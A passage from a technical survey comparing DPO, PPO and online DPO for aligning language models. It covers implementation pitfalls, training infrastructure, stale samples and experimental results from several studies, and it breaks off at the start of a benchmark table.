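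Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, tested the claim more directly. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset, using a grid of five β values from 0.01 to 0.5, several learning rates, and one or three epochs, and tested it on prompts from another dataset. The best DPO run beat the SFT model on 60.7% of prompts, but many runs did not improve on it. They also compared DPO with SimPO, a variant that has no reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. DPO won 47.5% of comparisons between the two methods' best runs and 44.3% between their 75th-percentile runs.

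DPO's performance fell by three points in a head-to-head comparison when it moved away from its best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues call this decline sharp, but it is not dramatic. They also widened the grid of settings until results levelled off or became extremely erratic, so it includes settings that an experienced developer would avoid. The study took about 86,000 GPU-hours across three methods, far beyond most academic budgets.

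The flat scores that Xu and colleagues found are compatible with these failures, because their sweep varied β by a factor of four at a fixed learning rate, while Ahrabian and colleagues varied β by a factor of 50 and also changed the learning rate and training length. A developer who stays near published settings on a similar model and dataset can probably expect a usable result from the first DPO run. On a new model or dataset, the evidence favours a small search over β, learning rate and stopping point, choosing between the runs by having their responses judged.

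## Implementation and infrastructure

A DPO trainer differs from a supervised fine-tuning program mainly in its data loader and its loss. A PPO trainer also has to generate text, score it and copy updated weights from the training program to the one that generates text, usually across several GPUs. Mistakes in either trainer rarely crash a run, and the loss still falls, so the only symptom may be a worse model.

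### Writing a DPO trainer

The data loader supplies each prompt twice, once with the chosen response and once with the rejected one, along with a mask that is 1 for response tokens and 0 for everything else. The rest fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
def response_logp(model, tokens, mask):
    logp = log_softmax(model(tokens))
    logp = pick(logp[:, :-1], tokens[:, 1:])   # position t predicts token t+1
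    return (logp * mask[:, 1:]).sum(dim=1)     # a sum, not an average

for chosen, rejected in loader:
    gap = response_logp(policy, *chosen) - response_logp(policy, *rejected)
    with no_gradient():
        ref_gap = response_logp(reference, *chosen) - response_logp(reference, *rejected)
    loss = -log_sigmoid(beta * (gap - ref_gap)).mean()
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
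```

The loss on the first batch is a useful check on a DPO implementation. The policy and the reference model are still identical, so the margin is zero and the loss must be log 2, or about 0.693. Any other value means the two models are not doing the same computation. One common cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and may be active in the policy but not in the reference model. The developer may also have loaded the wrong checkpoint as the reference, or changed the data after storing the reference log-probabilities.

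This check misses any error that affects both models equally:

- If the code averages the log-probabilities instead of summing them, a margin between two 200-token responses shrinks by a factor of 200, so β = 0.1 acts like β = 0.0005.
- An unmasked prompt is harmless, because its tokens have the same log-probabilities in both sequences and cancel. Unmasked padding does not cancel, since the two responses usually differ in length and need different amounts of it.
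- Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding. The mask then hides the real end of each response too, and the policy gets no training on when to stop. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, advise against this practice because models fine-tuned this way often keep writing. Cutting off long responses also removes their ending.
- Chat models use a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If the loader omits a marker, doubles it or uses another model's template, DPO trains the policy on a format that it won't meet in use.
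- Spaces matter as well. Tokenisers usually join a space to the word after it, so Huang and colleagues end their prompts without a space and start each response with one.

To catch these errors, a developer can decode a few training examples into text, including the markers, and print each token's log-probability. A fine-tuned model usually assigns a sensible response an average of about −1 or −2 nats per token. An average near −10 suggests that the code compared each prediction with the wrong token.

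### What PPO adds

PPO has to handle masks and templates too, and it also needs fast text generation. Training libraries generate text slowly. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang et al., 2024) found that vLLM, a library built for generation, was 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's transformers library at writing 128-token responses with a 7-billion-parameter model. Many systems therefore keep one copy of the policy in the training software and another in the generation software.

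After each update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the sampler. Copying them is quick, but converting them is harder because the trainer might split each matrix across eight GPUs and the sampler across two, and the two programs may name or merge layers differently. A failed transfer is easy to miss, since the sampler goes on producing fluent text from the old weights. Developers can test for it by comparing the log-probabilities that the two programs compute for the same response after a transfer.

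Even with identical weights, the sampling software and the training software compute slightly different log-probabilities for the same response because of rounding. Many systems therefore recompute the log-probabilities in the training software, so that PPO's ratio starts at 1, as it should. The responses still came from the sampler's slightly different distribution, so even a fresh batch is a little off-policy.

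Sampling settings can cause a much larger mismatch. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the sampler picks them with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the trainer takes its old probabilities from the sampler but computes its new ones without the temperature, the second token's ratio starts at 1.65, far outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

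PPO's four models can share the same GPUs, or each can run on its own. Separate GPUs are simpler to program, but some sit idle while others work. Sharing keeps the GPUs busier, but switching between generation and training takes time, and Noukhovitch and colleagues note that the latest text-generation libraries keep some data in GPU memory even during training. Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to CPU memory when running PPO on their largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

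Developers have more to monitor in PPO than in DPO. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists the quantities below, among others. The last column gives likely causes, based on how the algorithm works.

| Quantity | Healthy reading | Likely cause of a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of new to old token probabilities | near 1 | steps too large, or sampler and trainer disagree |
| Share of updates that reach the clipping limit | small | steps too large |
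| KL divergence from the reference model | grows slowly | β too low, or the policy is exploiting the reward model |
| Reward after the KL penalty | rises | weak learning signal, or a scoring error |
| Value loss | falls, then levels off | value model can't keep up with the policy |
| Entropy (how varied the policy's choices are) | falls slowly | collapse onto a few responses |
| Number of end-of-text tokens | about one per response | responses run into the length limit |

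### Which details mattered

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They documented 25 implementation details but measured the effect of only one, reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but it made little difference to the win rate among summaries of similar length. Huang and colleagues justified most of the other details by argument, though some of their figures show how much these details can matter.

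Handling the end-of-text token correctly is very important because the reward model is trained only on its output at that token. Its outputs at other tokens are meaningless and almost always negative. In one example, the correct score is 0.65. Code that read the score one token too early would get 0.24, two tokens too early −1.83, and near the start of the response between −4 and −7.

A response that reaches the length limit has no end-of-text token and so no valid score. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's code gave such responses a fixed score of −1, which penalizes them only if finished responses score higher. In two of the paper's examples, finished summaries from the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model scored −3.4 and −4.0, so a policy would earn a higher reward on those prompts by never finishing. Hugging Face's trainer instead subtracts a penalty from the unfinished response's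 score.

Other details matter less. Moving a prompt's padding from one side to the other changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by about 0.0005. Huang and colleagues also started the value model from the reward model. This worked for their summaries, which had at most 53 tokens, but Yuan and colleagues later blamed the same choice for PPO's collapse on long chains of reasoning.

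With these details in place, PPO needed little tuning. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every stage and model size, without a search, and ran four random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two runs of the smallest model drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and produced text without spaces between words, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Both runs had reached a higher reward after the KL penalty. Hugging Face correctly advises in its documentation that this reward should keep rising if training works, but it also rose in these failed runs. Reading a few summaries would have revealed the problem.

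Huang and colleagues also trained models with DPO on the data they used for their reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate. At all three model sizes, DPO's implicit reward ranked fewer validation pairs correctly than the reward model did. They suspect that DPO's task is harder because it has to change the probabilities of many tokens to produce a difference in reward that a reward model can produce with its output layer. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was six times the one Ivison and colleagues chose for DPO.

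### How a weak PPO baseline can mislead

Xu and colleagues started from a standard PPO implementation with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues and CodeLlama-34B on APPS. An APPS problem counted as solved if at least one of five attempts passed its tests.

| | Dialogue score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
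|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Xu and colleagues say only that it stabilises training, but a simple example suggests why it might matter so much here. Their programming reward was 10 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. If 5% of programs are correct and a poorly trained value model predicts 5 for all of them, the advantages are +5 for the correct programs and −5 for the rest, so most of the updates make the policy's own output less likely. After normalisation, the advantages are about +4.4 and −0.2, which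 gives the correct programs far more influence.

Larger batches help because successes are rare. At a 5% success rate, a batch of 64 contains about three correct programs, while the paper's default batch of 512 contains about 26. Moving the reference model slowly towards the current policy makes the KL penalty restrain the policy less, and the penalty no longer measures the distance from the starting model.

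In Xu and colleagues' table, normalisation made the largest difference at all three problem levels, although they write that the large batch brought the greatest benefit. On introductory problems, normalisation added 20.1 points, the large batch 4.2 and the moving reference 2.1. The order could matter, though, because each change was added to a system that already included the previous ones.

Iterative DPO, which samples new pairs in rounds, solved 34.2% of the introductory problems with the same model. This was 16 points better than baseline PPO but 10 points worse than PPO with all three changes. The baseline's code had no bug in the ordinary sense, so a researcher could have stopped there and reported that DPO was better. A comparison in which PPO loses is therefore weak evidence against the algorithm unless the paper shows that its PPO was competently tuned, for example by showing that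 it clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning.

The effect of the three changes depends on the task. On dialogue, together they added only 0.012 to PPO's score, and PPO already beat DPO's 0.611 without them. A weak DPO baseline can also make the comparison misleading. Xu and colleagues searched over batch sizes and tested a few values of β for DPO, but they don't report a search over learning rates.

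### How software tools moved the burden

Few teams now write all of this themselves. Hugging Face's TRL, which dates from 2020, provides trainers for several methods, including PPO and DPO. DeepSpeed-Chat, which Microsoft released in 2023, packaged the whole pipeline and switched the policy between training and generation on the same GPUs. Xu and colleagues built their PPO implementation on it.

Later tools mostly aimed to use GPUs more efficiently. OpenRLHF can place the models on separate groups of GPUs and uses vLLM for sampling. ReaLHF, where Xu and colleagues published their code, redistributes the models' weights across the cluster between stages to give each stage a suitable layout. HybridFlow, released as the open-source library verl, lets a developer write the training loop as a single program while the library handles placement and weight transfer. Besta and colleagues cite OpenRLHF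 and ReaLHF among the systems that showed that layouts designed for supervised training leave GPUs underused in reinforcement learning. Their 2026 survey still lists TRL, DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and HybridFlow among the general-purpose libraries, and describes OpenRLHF as supporting both PPO-style and GRPO-style training.

With these libraries, a team no longer has to write the weight transfer, but it still has to understand the system well enough to choose a layout, match library versions and work out which of several programs caused a failure.

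TRL still has a PPO trainer in 2026, but it is classed as experimental. The stable trainers in version 1.0, released in March, cover supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* announcement. Whether a trainer moves from experimental to stable depends on how much maintenance it needs relative to how many people use it. The documentation index of Hugging Face's *TRL* marks GRPO, RLOO and online DPO as supporting vLLM, but not PPO, so PPO runs in TRL use a slower generation method.

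TRL's PPO trainer and many of its default settings follow the paper by Huang and colleagues, and these defaults suit Reddit summaries. In Hugging Face's own test on the summaries, GPT-4o mini preferred the output of a 1-billion-parameter PPO model 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% before PPO. Other tasks need different settings. For example, the default response length of 53 tokens would cut off most answers from a chat assistant in mid-sentence. The penalty for a missing end-of-text token is also off by default, although the documentation recommends it.

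### Asynchronous training and stale samples

In the ordinary PPO loop, the trainer waits for the sampler to finish a batch, and then the sampler waits for the new weights. Asynchronous training runs them at the same time. While the trainer updates the policy on one batch, the sampler generates the next with slightly older weights, so the samples are stale. *DORA* (2026) describes one such system, which numbers the policy versions and allows a difference of at most $K$ between the version in training and the version that generated a response. Ordinary training corresponds to $K=0$.

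Noukhovitch and colleagues tested online DPO with a lag of one step. The first row below is for a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers GPT-4o compared with human-written ones. The second is for a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems.

| | Time, synchronous | Time, asynchronous | Result, synchronous | Result, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 230 | 142 | 57.2% wins | 57.2% wins |
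| Maths | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct |

The paper describes these runs as 38% and 68% faster, but the first figure is the reduction in time and the second is the increase in speed, so both runs took about 40% less time.

Asynchrony may not account for all of the speedup. In the maths experiment, the synchronous run apparently generated text with the slow training library, whereas the asynchronous run used vLLM. The chatbot comparison is cleaner because both runs used vLLM, with one GPU for generation and seven for training. But the synchronous version left one group of GPUs idle whenever the other was working, and Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous libraries would probably outperform their system.

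In one experiment on how much it hurts PPO to train on stale samples, meaning those written by an earlier version of the model, a 410-million-parameter model wrote $N$ batches of summaries at once and then trained on them one at a time. PPO performed best at $N=1$, where every update uses fresh samples, and did about as well at $N=2$. Its win rate fell as $N$ increased further. Stale samples seemed mainly to slow PPO down, since its win rate at a given distance from the starting model was about the same for every $N$.

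Online DPO tolerated stale samples much better than PPO or RLOO, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. To test whether this was because online DPO trains on two responses per prompt, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses. That method performed poorly on stale samples, which suggests that online DPO's tolerance comes from the comparison in its loss. Larger policies also tolerated staleness better, but they tested this only with online DPO, so it may not apply to PPO.

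Speeding up training further increased drift. In one experiment, generation took half as long as training, so the sampler could generate four responses per prompt instead of two. Training on only the best and worst of the four reached the same win rate about 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but with a higher KL divergence.

Later papers mostly report that a small lag is safe. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that stale samples have a negligible effect once the loss corrects for them, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) found training stable when the sampler received new weights every one to four steps. The documentation of nano-verl, a library apparently derived from verl, describes a mode with a lag of exactly one step.

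Larger lags are riskier because of the correction itself. It weights each response by how much more likely the current policy is to write it than the old one was. As the two policies diverge, a few responses get enormous weights. If one response in a batch of 64 has a weight of 50 and the others have a weight of 1, the batch is only about as informative as five equally weighted responses:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{113^2}{2563}\approx 5$$

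This quantity is the effective sample size. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that its collapse reliably predicts the rise in gradient noise. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and they report stable training even with samples 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) claims that a method designed for old samples matches or beats GRPO on maths and programming. The staleness a run can tolerate therefore depends heavily on the loss.

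### Difficulties specific to PPO

Most of this engineering comes with any online method:

| What a team must get right | DPO | Online DPO | RLOO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, templates and end-of-text tokens | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sampling software and weight transfer | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scoring of new responses | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ratio to the old policy's probabilities | no | no | no | yes | yes |
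| Value model and per-token advantages | no | no | no | no | yes |

The standard versions of online DPO and RLOO don't use PPO's importance ratio, but may need a similar correction if their samples are stale. Online DPO can also work with less frequent weight transfers. The semi-online version in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* updates the sampler only periodically.

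Only the last row is specific to PPO, but it includes a second model, the value model, to train, place and save, along with the failures described earlier. TRL's classification is consistent with this, since it lists RLOO and GRPO as stable but not PPO. The value model can't fully explain the classification, though, because TRL also lists online DPO, which has no value model, as experimental.

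## Fresh samples versus a fixed dataset

DPO and PPO use different losses, and ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset of responses while PPO trains on fresh samples. The DPO loss doesn't depend on who wrote the responses or when, so a developer can also run DPO on fresh samples. If PPO beats ordinary DPO, either the loss or the fresh samples could be the reason, and experiments with other combinations of loss and data can show which.

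| Source of the responses | DPO loss | Policy-gradient loss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed dataset | offline DPO | rare, because the correction for old samples breaks down |
| New samples after each pass over the prompts | iterative DPO | rare, for the same reason |
| New samples from a copy of the policy refreshed every few steps | semi-online DPO | asynchronous PPO and GRPO |
| New samples from the current policy at every step | online DPO | PPO, RLOO and GRPO |

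Online DPO is more complex than offline DPO because it needs sampling software, as PPO does, and a way to score the new responses. People are too slow to score them during training, so the scorer has to be a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a program that checks answers.

### The online DPO loop

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described online DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. One step works as follows.

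1. Take a batch of prompts, which need no answers or labels.
2. Let the current policy write two or more responses to each prompt.
3. Score the responses, and make the best one the chosen response and the worst one the rejected response. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, drop the prompt.
4. Compute the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model, and take one gradient step on the DPO loss.
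5. Copy the new weights to the sampler, discard the pairs and return to the first step.

Iterative DPO samples and scores responses for the whole set of prompts before it trains on any of them. With 64,000 prompts and batches of 64, the sampler's weights are up to 1,000 steps old by the end of a round. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes the range from online to offline DPO by $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the sampler's weights. Online DPO has $s=1$, offline DPO has $s=\infty$, and semi-online DPO lies between them.

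The developer also has to choose whether to keep the reference model fixed or replace it with a newer copy of the policy at each refresh. Replacing it lets drift build up over the run, but was the safer choice in the Meta team's maths experiments. With a fixed reference model, online DPO's responses collapsed in length, becoming very short, and the validation reward fell too.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

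A fixed dataset can match the policy at the start of training but stop reflecting its outputs as the policy changes. Suppose a model invents a citation in 1% of its answers, and a developer builds 10,000 pairs from its samples. About 200 of the 20,000 responses contain an invented citation. Labellers preferred detailed answers, so DPO makes the model's answers more detailed, and the share with invented citations rises to 20%. The dataset still contains only about 200 examples of the problem. If the developer sampled new pairs at this point, 36% of them would contain at least one invented citation, and with a scorer that could recognise these, DPO would have many more examples to train against.

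This is a milder, more realistic form of the three-action counterexample, in which DPO moved probability to a response that no pair contained. Here the dataset contains the bad behaviour, but in proportion to how often the old policy produced it.

Pairs from other models have a different weakness, which is that they may not contain the mistakes the trained model makes. If a small model often makes arithmetic slips and both responses in a pair come from large models that never do, the pair may improve the small model's tone or structure, but it gives DPO no slip to make less likely. Such pairs can still be useful, because they can contain good answers that the small model would almost never write by itself. Ivison and colleagues got their best results on UltraFeedback, which consists of pairs from other models.

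In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) directly tested the effect of the responses' source. They trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs built from its own responses in seven languages, then repeated the training with responses from the smaller aya-3B, changing nothing else. They describe the contrast as sharp. But when one model was trained on all seven languages together, its average gain on a set of European-language tests was 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 points with aya-3B's, and aya-3B's responses did better in Danish and Italian. aya-3B was the only outside model tested and also the weaker of the two, so the difference could be due to the quality of its responses or to their source.

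### Why new samples help without new human labels

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use, so scoring a new response adds no new human judgement to the training. It isn't obvious why sampling new responses should help.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) answer with the idea of coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the dataset writes response $y$. A dataset covers a policy $\pi$ well if the ratio

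$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

stays below some moderate limit for every response. If the source writes a certain response once in a million samples and the policy writes it half the time, the ratio is 500,000, and the dataset almost certainly says nothing about half of the policy's output.

Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every policy that training could produce. This amounts to covering every response, because a policy could put all its probability on any one of them. For online reinforcement learning, it is enough for the data to cover the policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. The KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples and keeps it in that region, so any errors the reward model makes elsewhere have little effect.

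This is a worst-case result. No real dataset covers every possible response, but DPO often works anyway. Networks generalise from the responses in their training data to similar ones, which the theorem doesn't rely on. The result still suggests a remedy. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, estimated on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels or reward model, only the reference model's probabilities. This version outperformed plain DPO in their experiments, which indicates that some of the benefit of fresh samples comes from better control of drift from the reference model.

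*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, starting with a case where reinforcement learning has no advantage. If the reward functions the reward model can express correspond one-to-one with policies, then fitting a reward model and optimising it perfectly gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs. The extra stage can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any.

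They explain the advantage seen in practice by arguing that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Most readers can tell whether a summary leaves out a text's main point, though many of them would struggle to write a good one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated one. The reward model learns the rule for judging answers, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that do well by that rule. DPO searches all policies that fit the preference pairs, including many that are bad at writing new answers.

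If this explanation is right, online training should have no advantage on tasks where writing an answer is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by cutting the task down to two-word summaries, and online DPO no longer beat offline DPO.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports a result that fits the idea that judging is easier to learn. They trained models of 125 million and 500 million parameters on the same human labels, both as reward models and with DPO. The reward models agreed with held-out human labels 65% of the time on average, while the DPO models agreed only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The gap may be partly an artefact, because according to one description of the test, the DPO models ranked two responses by their plain probabilities, which favours short ones.

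### When each approach should win

Neither explanation addresses how well the models can express what they have to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) examine the possible cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming that both methods have unlimited data and optimise perfectly. They judge the resulting policies by the objective that both methods share, calculated with the true reward. In the table, "RLHF" means the two-stage method with a separate reward model.

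| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are both optimal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

The second row agrees with the example by Gopalan and colleagues in which a policy with a single weight moved in the wrong direction under DPO. Fresh samples don't always help in this case. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which online DPO is no better than offline DPO, even with a sampler designed for it. This sampler draws some pairs from the current policy. For the other pairs, it takes one response from a version of the policy that amplifies its differences from the reference model and one from a version that reduces them. When the policy can express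 the optimum and is already near it, online DPO with this sampler follows almost the same gradient as the shared objective. The approximation gets worse when the policy's implicit reward is far from the true one.

In the last row, online DPO can beat both of the other methods when the reward model and the policy have matching limits. But this analysis assumes that online DPO gets true human preferences for its new samples, while a real run usually gets a reward model's estimates. This case is therefore better evidence for the value of new labels than for the value of new samples.

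It is hard to know which row describes a real project. The third row is more likely when a small reward model is paired with a large policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for a policy of 175 billion. The second row is more likely when the task is easy to check but hard to do.

Shi and colleagues also compare the methods on limited data when both models are expressive enough. If the true reward depends on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features, DPO's estimation error with $n$ comparisons is at least proportional to $d/n$. A reward model fitted to use few features can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

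This supports the argument that a simple rule for judging takes less data to learn, but the calculation depends on how reward-model training favours simple rules. The factor of 14 comes from an estimator that strictly limits the number of features, which makes it impractical to compute for large problems. A practical alternative that penalises large weights has a guaranteed error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. In the same example, again ignoring constants, this error is lower than DPO's minimum error only when there are fewer than roughly 14,500 comparisons. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator, so a real reward model may or may not gain this advantage.

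### The 2024 experiments

The first experiments to change only the source of the responses date from 2024. They used models far weaker than current open ones, so the exact margins they measured are mostly of historical interest.

Guo and colleagues compared online and offline versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC, using a large language model to label the new pairs during online training. Human raters preferred the online version's output about 66% of the time on average. But the labels came from a stronger model that had not learned from the offline pairs, so the online runs may have gained from new information as well as from fresh samples. Online labelling also let the researchers shorten the policy's answers without collecting new data, by changing the labelling model's instructions to ask for shorter answers.

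Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), also at Google DeepMind, tried to find the cause in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. They used the same loss for both kinds of training and compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that one couldn't win merely by drifting further. Online training won on summaries and on several kinds of dialogue. They then tested one explanation after another:

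- *Missing responses.* They saved the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them as an offline dataset. Offline training still did worse, although it now had exactly the same responses.
- *Poor responses.* Offline datasets with better responses helped but did not close the gap.
- *Poor ranking.* Policies from offline training were actually better at telling which of two responses was preferred. They were worse at writing.
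- *The contrast between two responses.* The gap also appeared when they trained only on the better response of each pair.
- *Model size.* Larger policies did not remove the gap.

The shuffling experiment is the most informative of these. Offline training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run exactly. Shuffling kept the same pairs but broke the match between each pair and the current policy. This counts against coverage as a full explanation, at least if coverage only means that the dataset contains the right responses.

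In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested when fresh samples matter. They used language models and small artificial problems in which they could control where the best responses lay. Fresh samples helped most when the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. When it already wrote them fairly often, offline data did nearly as well. The need for fresh samples therefore depends on how far the policy has to move from the reference model. Losses that lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO's does, also beat imitating good responses alone, and this benefit added to that of fresh samples.

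### How often the sampler needs new weights

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives the clearest measurements of training setups between fully offline and fully online. The Meta team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two tasks, maths and chat. For maths, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect response picked at random. For chat, the prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair.

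The offline runs also used Llama's own responses, generated before training began, so their disadvantage can't come from outside data. In the table, Math500 and NuminaMath are sets of maths problems, and Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, is a chat benchmark judged by a GPT-4 model.

| Method | Steps between refreshes | Math500, % | NuminaMath, % | AlpacaEval 2, % | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
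| Before training | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO produced roughly half the improvement of online DPO on both maths and chat. In maths, a refresh every 100 steps recovered the rest. On Math500, the semi-online and online runs differed by less than the margin of error, while the offline run scored about 5 points lower. The error estimates come from sampling 50 answers per problem rather than repeating the training, so they exclude variation between training runs.

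Chat needed more frequent refreshes. With a refresh every 100 steps, training was too unstable under the settings the team used for this task. The dataset had only 1,000 prompts, and training went through all of them in 32 steps, so the sampler would have answered every prompt about three times before it got new weights. On Arena-Hard, semi-online DPO with a refresh every 10 steps scored 7 points below online DPO, well outside the margin of error, although the team concludes that the two methods perform similarly.

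The choice between DPO and GRPO made less difference than the choice between offline and online training. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, and the two were nearly equal in maths. This is the best available evidence that much of ordinary DPO's disadvantage comes from its fixed data rather than its loss. However, the study used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and it didn't test PPO itself, since GRPO has no value model.

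The results also fit Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that online DPO tolerates old samples better than PPO does. The pairs only have to be informative about the policy's current behavior, and a policy trained with a small learning rate doesn't change much in 100 steps.

Online DPO training often diverged suddenly. The team reduced this by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that prevents very large steps when gradients are tiny. In maths, the policy's choices became much less varied in all online and semi-online runs. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher, so the team chose checkpoints by a reward adjusted for length. The team also tried to make better use of the samples by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, and separately by adding GRPO's loss to DPO's, but neither made a real difference.

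### Studies in which fixed data held up

In the CROCO experiments, online DPO did not improve on offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues built the offline pairs by sampling 64 responses per prompt from the policy, scoring them with a reward model, and taking the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. For the rejected one, they took the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score, because earlier work had found that the worst response makes a less useful contrast. On Danish tasks, offline training gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept them, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more.

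Zhang and colleagues blame a feedback loop, in which a policy trained against a live, external reward model amplifies that model's biases. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Meta team's chat experiments also used an external reward model, and online DPO did far better there. The choice of tests may matter more. The CROCO comparison tested reading comprehension, knowledge and grammar, and a reward model that judges the general quality of responses gives little direct information about those. Limited compute also left the online run with only 16 responses per prompt to choose from. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method.

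Afzali and colleagues found a clearer limit, which concerns the quality of the scorer. They trained a very small model on 30% of a dataset's human labels, used it to label the remaining pairs and trained a larger model on those with DPO. Each pair's loss had a weight that reflected the small model's confidence:

$$C=2\,\big(\sigma(\text{score gap})-0.5\big)$$

A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so uncertain labels hardly count. With this weighting and fixed pairs, a 7-billion-parameter policy's responses beat those of the SFT model 70.6% of the time on average, compared with 65.1% after ordinary DPO on all the human labels. A reward model judged the responses, and each result came from a single run.

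When the same small model labelled fresh samples in an online loop, performance was much worse than in online DPO with a dedicated reward model. Afzali and colleagues explain that the small model had learned from the fixed dataset's responses, and the policy's new responses became less and less like them. A labeller that agrees with people only about 65% of the time can therefore be good enough for a fixed dataset but fail in online training, which needs a scorer that stays accurate as the policy changes.

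The practical case for fixed data is strongest when samples are slow and expensive to collect. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. In a trial run with GRPO, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes each, and bursts of requests risked making the search service fail. They therefore trained the final 8-billion-parameter agent offline, with supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 recorded searches and DPO on 21,000 pairs. To build the pairs, they had the fine-tuned agent attempt each task several times and used a language model to score the attempts. Pairing the two best with the two worst gave up to four pairs per task.

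The table compares it with two agents that trained online, on six benchmarks for research agents.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
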